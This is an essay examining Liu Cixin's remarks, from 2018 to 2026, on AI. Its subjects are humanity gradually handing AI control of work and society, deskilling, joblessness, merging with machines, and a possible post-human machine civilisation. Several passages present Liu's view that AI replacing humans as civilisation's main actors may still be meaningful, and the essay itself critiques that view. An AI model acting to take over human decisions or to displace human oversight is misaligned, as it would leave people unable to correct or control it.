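His example was wheat, which he took from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. Liu thought it made more sense to say that wheat domesticated people than that people domesticated wheat. As Lin Di reported, he pointed out that farmers water wheat, plough for it and rid it of insects, generation after generation, to grow as much of it as possible. He said that wheat therefore controlled people to some degree without their realising it.

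Wheat has no intentions, so saying it controls people only means that they organise their lives around it and help it spread. The same is true of coffee. Harari's own version is more alarming. He thinks early farmers worked harder and ate worse than foragers but couldn't go back, because farming had made the population grow. If ploughing let a village grow from 100 people to 110, he argues, ten would have had to starve for the rest to return to the old life, and nobody would have volunteered.

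Liu described a similar trap at the March 2026 panel, after the investor Mi Lei asked whether people who outsource their thinking to AI are evolving or degenerating. In the transcript by 米 and colleagues, Liu says people will first hand over repetitive and fairly unimportant work and some minor powers. AI will then gradually take on more important decisions, until it has taken over perhaps most work and most of the running of society. He called this a road of no return. AI might give the power back if people asked, but they might not want it and would no longer know how to use it. By then, he said, it would hardly matter whether anyone called this evolution, because humans would no longer be the main actors in civilisation.

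This argument depends mainly on people losing skills they don't use, not on machines being hostile, and there is some evidence that people do lose them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but the drop took only months.

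An institution can recover a skill if it notices the loss in time. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, because an enemy might disrupt GPS. That was fairly easy, since the stars and the textbooks were still there. If AI ran an electricity grid too complex for people to run, retraining the old engineers wouldn't be enough. People would also have to return to a simpler grid, and some might have to go without power, much like Harari's villagers.

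Liu had sounded more reassuring on his May 2023 livestream, though reports differ on how much. In the remark Quin quotes, he said flatly that AI would not rule humanity as it does in science fiction. According to TechNode's *Renowned science fiction writer Liu Cixin admits use of ChatGPT for speechwriting* (2023), he predicted only that AI wouldn't rule humanity "any time soon". Global Times paraphrased him as saying that such rule currently exists only in fiction.

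If Liu meant a conquest by rebellious machines, all three versions are consistent with the handover, which involves no conquest. If he meant that AI would never run society, he had changed his mind by 2026. The first reading is more likely, because he had already written in 2016 that people would give up their autonomy step by step.

### Zhang's and Zhou's replies

The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan was the most optimistic panellist. He said that industrial technology basically makes up for human defects, with machines compensating for weak muscles, vehicles for slow legs, and now AI for limited memory and intelligence. He used AI every day, had built an agent to work as his teaching assistant, and felt that he and AI were evolving together. He didn't think it would really replace or threaten people, who would keep curiosity, imagination and creativity as their niche. He said people would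 deal with a threat once they recognised it.

The comparison with vehicles works as long as the driver still chooses where to go. Liu was worried about handing over that choice too, and people might not recognise this as a threat, because each step would make life easier. Zhang later raised a related problem. Scientists and programmers become experts by doing basic work first, so he asked where the next experts would come from if AI did that work.

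Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 expected a divide between people who can't use or manage AI, who may come to depend on it, and those who build and direct it, who keep the initiative. He thought taste would be the core human skill, because readers might ignore a novel generated with one click and AI would still need a person like Liu to guide it. But he admitted that few people use AI to think harder. He said some are satisfied after two exchanges, while others argue with it for two days and reach a different result.

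Zhou's experience with programming suggests that even the second group may not stay in charge for long. The agents wrote code faster than he could read it, and managing several at once exhausted him. He expected people to delegate part of the work at first and eventually all of it, including review and maintenance, until they could no longer program and had lost control of their software. He expected these people, who direct AI for a living, to end up in roughly the same position Liu expects for everyone else.

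### Riots or leisure

In 2018 Liu thought people who worried about AI taking jobs were worrying about the wrong outcome. He described two possible futures. In the first, society fails to adapt, huge numbers of people can't find work, and they wreck computers and networks the way English textile workers called Luddites wrecked machines in the 1810s. In the second, society finds a new way to share wealth, machines do most of the work, and everyone lives comfortably while working little or not at all.

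Liu thought the first future was bright and the second dark, the opposite of what most people say. According to Lin's report, he defended the first by saying that such unrest has happened many times and society can still go on developing. Lin doesn't explain why Liu feared the second.

He gave a likely reason the next month in his Clarke Award speech, which Sina (2018) published. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, people have cities in space and nuclear-powered ships that reach Saturn. By 2018, Liu said, nobody had gone back to the Moon, and people travelled no farther into space than the distance the high-speed train through his city covers in two hours. He complained that information technology had built an ever more comfortable nest, where people were losing interest in space and preferred to visit it in virtual reality.

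This matters so much to him because of what he thinks civilisation is for. He told the IDG audience that humanity has two possible ultimate goals, to spread its civilisation through the universe or to let every individual live a happy and fulfilled life. He said the two sometimes conflict and people haven't worked out which one they want. In *The Dark Forest*, the survivors of a catastrophe adopt the motto of giving civilisation to the years, not years to civilisation, which roughly means that living well matters more than lasting long. Liu reversed the motto at the talk. Someone who cares mainly about happiness should prefer leisure to riots, but someone who wants civilisation to spread should worry more about contentment, because it could end that spread, while riots would only set it back.

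Comfort probably didn't end the Moon landings, though. The United States stopped in 1972, before most people had used a computer. It had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon and didn't want to pay for more trips. Exploration also doesn't need most people to take part. Charles Darwin had enough money never to need a job, and he still spent his life doing scientific research.

Liu's calm about unrest is hard to reconcile with his other remarks. The Shipindao summary reports that in earlier interviews he contrasted AI with the Industrial Revolution, after which the share of Americans who farmed fell from a majority to 1 percent. He said the impact of AI taking people's jobs would be 100 times as strong. Former farmers found other work. If machines do that work too, the unrest would have no obvious end, and we could learn little from past unrest about whether society would recover.

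By March 2026 Liu was less sure which future was worse. He described the same two possibilities, but said it was really hard to judge which was good and which was dangerous. He said the principle that those who don't work don't eat might no longer apply. He still called comfort a possible trap, and found it hard to imagine what would happen to the spirit and culture of a humanity sunk in it. He didn't explain why he had become less sure, but AI may be part of the reason, since idle humans would no longer bring exploration to an end if machines could continue it.

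### Joining the machines

At the panel, Mi Lei expressed the hope that people and machines would combine into a new kind of intelligence, a descendant of humanity that could survive among the stars. Liu suspected that this was only a comforting thought. He asked how much it would matter to add a small human part if AI is already far ahead.

Chess gives a rough idea of the problem. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won a tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Human partners were useful because chess programs still made mistakes that a person could catch. Today's programs are so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

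Liu's doubts about the state of brain science also applied to brain-computer interfaces. Current interfaces recognise patterns in brain waves and translate them into commands. He said sending a memory or a conscious state from one brain to another is much harder.

He was far more welcoming in the interview that *People's Daily* published that October. He said that brain-computer interfaces and similar technologies were advancing rapidly alongside AI, and people and AI might well merge. In Chen's Chinese text, he adds that people can't beat AI but can join it. The English version in *People's Daily* uses the more polite phrase "learn to integrate with it".

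In March, Liu said that merging with AI would hardly help, but in October he offered it as a reason to be less afraid of a singularity, without answering his earlier objection. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since people could merge with AI even if it made little difference.

He has also considered moving people into machines altogether. In his story *The Wandering Earth*, humanity escapes a disaster in the solar system by pushing the whole planet away. At the panel he said that if he rewrote the story now, people would have the more obvious option of uploading themselves to a server. All of humanity would then fit into a very small machine and be much easier to save.

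An uploaded person would be more than a small part of someone else's mind. But uploading would probably require an even better understanding of the brain than the interfaces Liu was sceptical about, and it would not by itself make people cleverer. To keep up with AI, uploaded people would have to alter their minds, perhaps so much that it would be hard to say whether the original people had survived.

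### A future that may not belong to humans

Despite all this, Liu says he loves AI. He told *People's Daily* that most people worry about whether it will replace or conquer humanity, and that his own attitude was a little unusual. He said human intelligence and strength are limited because people evolved to survive in the wild and not in space. In his view, people could never spread their civilisation through the universe with their present abilities, but AI can break through those limits. He concluded that AI points to the future of Earth's civilisation, and that this future may not belong to humans but still has meaning.

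Liu's view is again slightly softer in the English translation. In Chen's Chinese text, humanity's greatest ambitions may ultimately have to rely on AI, whereas in the English AI is only "a catalyst". In the same interview, according to Chen's English report, Liu also called AI a philosophical "other" that might one day put human survival in question.

Liu's affection for AI follows from a view of science he held before ChatGPT existed. In 2018, according to Shine's *Sci-fi author speaks of our shared destiny*, he told students at NYU Shanghai that science should have no forbidden zones. He thought hindering science was a bigger risk than the drastic development of any one technology. In Germany that October, Wang recorded him saying that the greatest danger of science and technology was to stop developing them. He granted that they could cause disasters and had nearly destroyed humanity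 through nuclear weapons, and he said Chinese intellectuals disagreed with him. But he argued that everything on Earth eventually ends and that only technology can let a species leave.

He still thought so in 2026, when he quoted H. G. Wells at the panel as saying that humanity will either fill the universe or die out. Zhou partly agreed. He said civilisation might decline without AI, because physics had gone many years without a fundamental breakthrough and chemical energy would barely get people out of the solar system.

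This argument concerns a very long timescale. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and an extra thousand years spent developing AI carefully would be a tiny fraction of that time. The danger of stopping science for ever is therefore a poor reason to oppose slowing down one branch of it. Liu could reply that a war or an asteroid might come first, or that pauses tend to last, as the pause in Moon landings did.

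Even if civilisation can't leave Earth without AI, the journey may not be worth making with no people left. To argue that it is, Liu must also assume that it matters whether a civilisation continues without its founders. Many people believe something similar about their own lives and want their children or their books to outlast them. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring.

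Liu came close to stating the premise in the IDG talk, when he said that the end of humanity need not be a tragedy. His example was a story about a couple who live happily together and die at a hundred, which nobody would call tragic. But that couple had a full life, and if machines replaced humanity within the next few decades, it would be more like dying young, at least on the timescale Liu uses to argue for leaving Earth.

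Nick Bostrom gives the best reason to doubt the premise. In *Superintelligence* he imagines a society with astonishing technology but no conscious beings, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Unconscious machines could fill the galaxy with cities and telescopes, but nobody would enjoy the cities or wonder at what the telescopes found. It is hard to see who would find such a future meaningful. A machine that feels nothing does not have a life that matters to it, as a child who outlives its parents does.

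Liu could answer with his 2023 argument that a complex enough machine might develop thoughts and feelings. But he only said this was "not impossible", which is weak grounds for entrusting a civilisation to machines. His reasons for sending AI into space also apply to a machine that feels nothing, since it could fly the ship just as well.

Even conscious machines might not preserve what people value. The historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan made a related objection in a 2007 debate with Liu, reprinted in *Vzglyad so zvezd*. Liu asked him to suppose that the two of them and a woman who was present were the last people alive, and that the men could survive and preserve civilisation only by eating her. Liu argued that they should, because otherwise the work of Shakespeare and Einstein would be lost with them. Jiang refused, arguing that people who did this would have lost their humanity and would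 hardly be worth saving.

Jiang's objection also applies to AI. Machines could preserve every book without caring about anything in them. Liu can't easily appeal to permanent values, since he told his German audience that eternal morality is an illusion and that morality has to change with technology and society. A machine civilisation might then find its own existence meaningful by standards that people today would find appalling.

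But people have to decide whether to build it before it exists, and they can only use their own standards. *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (2023), an essay on technology and human nature, makes a similar point about posthumanism, a school of thought that rejects putting humans at the centre of ethics. It argues that people who are not yet posthuman need to consider the consequences of abandoning that human-centred view. Liu hasn't entirely abandoned it himself. When *People's Daily* asked him about space, he said he would most like to press up against the window there and look back at Earth.
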